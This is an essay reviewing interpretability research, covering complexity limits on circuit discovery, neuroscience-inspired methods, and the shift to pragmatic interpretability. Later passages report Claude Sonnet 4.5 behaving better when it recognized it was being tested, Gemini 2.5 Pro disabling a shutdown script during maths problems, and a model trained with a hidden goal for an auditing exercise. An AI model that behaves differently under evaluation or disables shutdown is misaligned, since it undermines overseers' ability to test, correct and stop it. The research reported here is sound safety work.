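In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how the time needed to find circuits grows with network size. They considered plain layered networks, like the MLPs inside transformers, and assumed that the researcher knows every weight. One problem was to find the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the whole network. They proved that many such problems are intractable, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Some stay intractable for shallow networks, and some even when an approximate answer would do.

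Fifty units allow about 10¹⁵ possible circuits. Testing a million circuits a second would take about 36 years, and adding ten more units would make the test take about 1,000 times longer. A better search can often skip most of the circuits, but the proofs imply that no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) make the same argument about explaining minds from their physical parts. They prove that the task is hard even with no practical obstacles to studying the system, and that approximating the answer is hard too. Their result supports the view that better recording won't be enough.

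These proofs concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier to analyze. The program that found counters in netlists used a logic solver, and the general problem such solvers are built for is also intractable in the worst case. The solvers usually succeed on chips because engineers build chips in regular ways. Training may also produce helpful regularities, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

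Adolfi and colleagues think some easier questions are still worth asking. One is how to find a working circuit that needs at least one of its units. If a researcher lines up 1,000 units and removes them one by one from one end, the circuit must break at some point, because the full set works and the empty set doesn't. A search that repeatedly halves the range finds such a point in about ten tests. The resulting circuit may contain many useless units, but the researcher has found one that matters in that setting.

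### What neuroscience's experience recommends

Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau argue in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* that neuroscientists should apply their methods to artificial networks, mainly to test the methods. Lindsay thinks trained networks suit this better than a microprocessor does because, like brains, they learn and have units that add up weighted inputs and work in parallel. She told The Transmitter that if the two fields merged, neuroscience would probably benefit most.

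She also prefers networks whose workings nobody knows, because knowing the answer can guide a researcher towards it, as the list of known signals guided Jonas and Kording. She would judge a method by whether its explanations correctly predict new experiments. But if a method finds nothing, this test can't show whether the method is poor or the network has no short explanation. Researchers can find out by trying the method on a network with a planted circuit, so they need both kinds of test.

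Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that interpretability researchers too often stop once they have located a component. In one line of work, researchers found where a language model seemed to store a fact, but that location was a poor guide to where to edit the model to change the fact. Vilas and colleagues recommend first defining the task exactly, then proposing a procedure, the basic operations it needs and the parts that carry them out, and revising each in light of the others. They also argue that bottom-up work has hidden assumptions, starting with the choice of what to measure.

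Starting from a defined task is difficult because researchers may not know what they are looking for. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that if each part of a network must match one operation in an algorithm written down beforehand, the search can't discover an unexpected algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found trigonometry in a network because they examined its weights without expecting it. Vilas and colleagues allow for such discoveries, since they want findings about the parts to change the higher-level account. This seems right, but it doesn't explain where the first good hypothesis comes from.

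Hu and colleagues offer six principles, numbered from zero, for deciding what an experiment has established:

0. What researchers observe depends on how they measure it. Patching results, for example, can change with the choice of replacement input.
1. The choice of unit (a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many units) is a hypothesis to test.
2. Information that researchers can decode may not be information the network uses.
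3. Showing that a component matters does not show what it does.
4. Knowing what each component does does not show how the components work together.
5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider their choice of unit.

Following the third principle would have prevented anyone from seriously concluding that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs and predict which quantities an intervention should and should not change. The principles help more with spotting weak inferences than with coming up with good ideas.

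### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the bottom-up programme. They write that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field wrongly assumes that researchers can reduce such complex systems to mechanisms people can grasp. A model that takes up terabytes may have no explanation short enough for anyone to understand. They recommend studying models at a higher level, as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

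Their argument, which resembles Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go, is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one behaviour, which may have a short explanation even if the model doesn't. Simon and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the detail, a mathematical theory of how networks learn. It would describe broad statistics and leave particular mechanisms to interpretability, much as physicists and biologists divide their work. Such a theory might predict how fast a model improves, but it wouldn't show whether that model has a hidden goal.

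Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2025 that he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also argued that interpretability could help scientists learn from models that predict protein and DNA sequences well but in ways people can't follow. The best safety argument for an ambitious programme is that partial methods can detect a danger but can't easily rule one out. For example, an engineer who has identified 68% of a chip's gates can't be sure that the rest don't contain a sabotage circuit.

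In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that near-complete accounts of networks still seem "far out of reach", while very incomplete ones have already been useful. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete test tasks.

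Nanda opened a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activity associated with that recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They didn't need a full account of the model to discover this, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler direction.

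The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity using few features. The team learned more by testing them on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

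The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without internal evidence. While working through a list of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had tested a psychological explanation with a behavioural experiment, much as Krakauer did for the slowness of patients with Parkinson's disease. This approach wouldn't work on a model whose written reasoning misrepresented what drove its behaviour.

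*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who follow this approach do the work of studying a model's internals and then have to compete with methods that ignore them. The projects that survive are those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made a related point, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be useful.

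The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but thinks too many already prefer it. The team also replies that a test task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The test has a known answer, so the ambitious side has no reason to object to it.

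Researchers still disagree about how long to explore without such a test. Google DeepMind's team recommends checking for results after about two weeks. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores a puzzling behaviour with whatever tools seem useful until it has an explanation, and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. The Google DeepMind team calls Lindsey's group unusually successful with this approach but doubts that most researchers could safely copy it.
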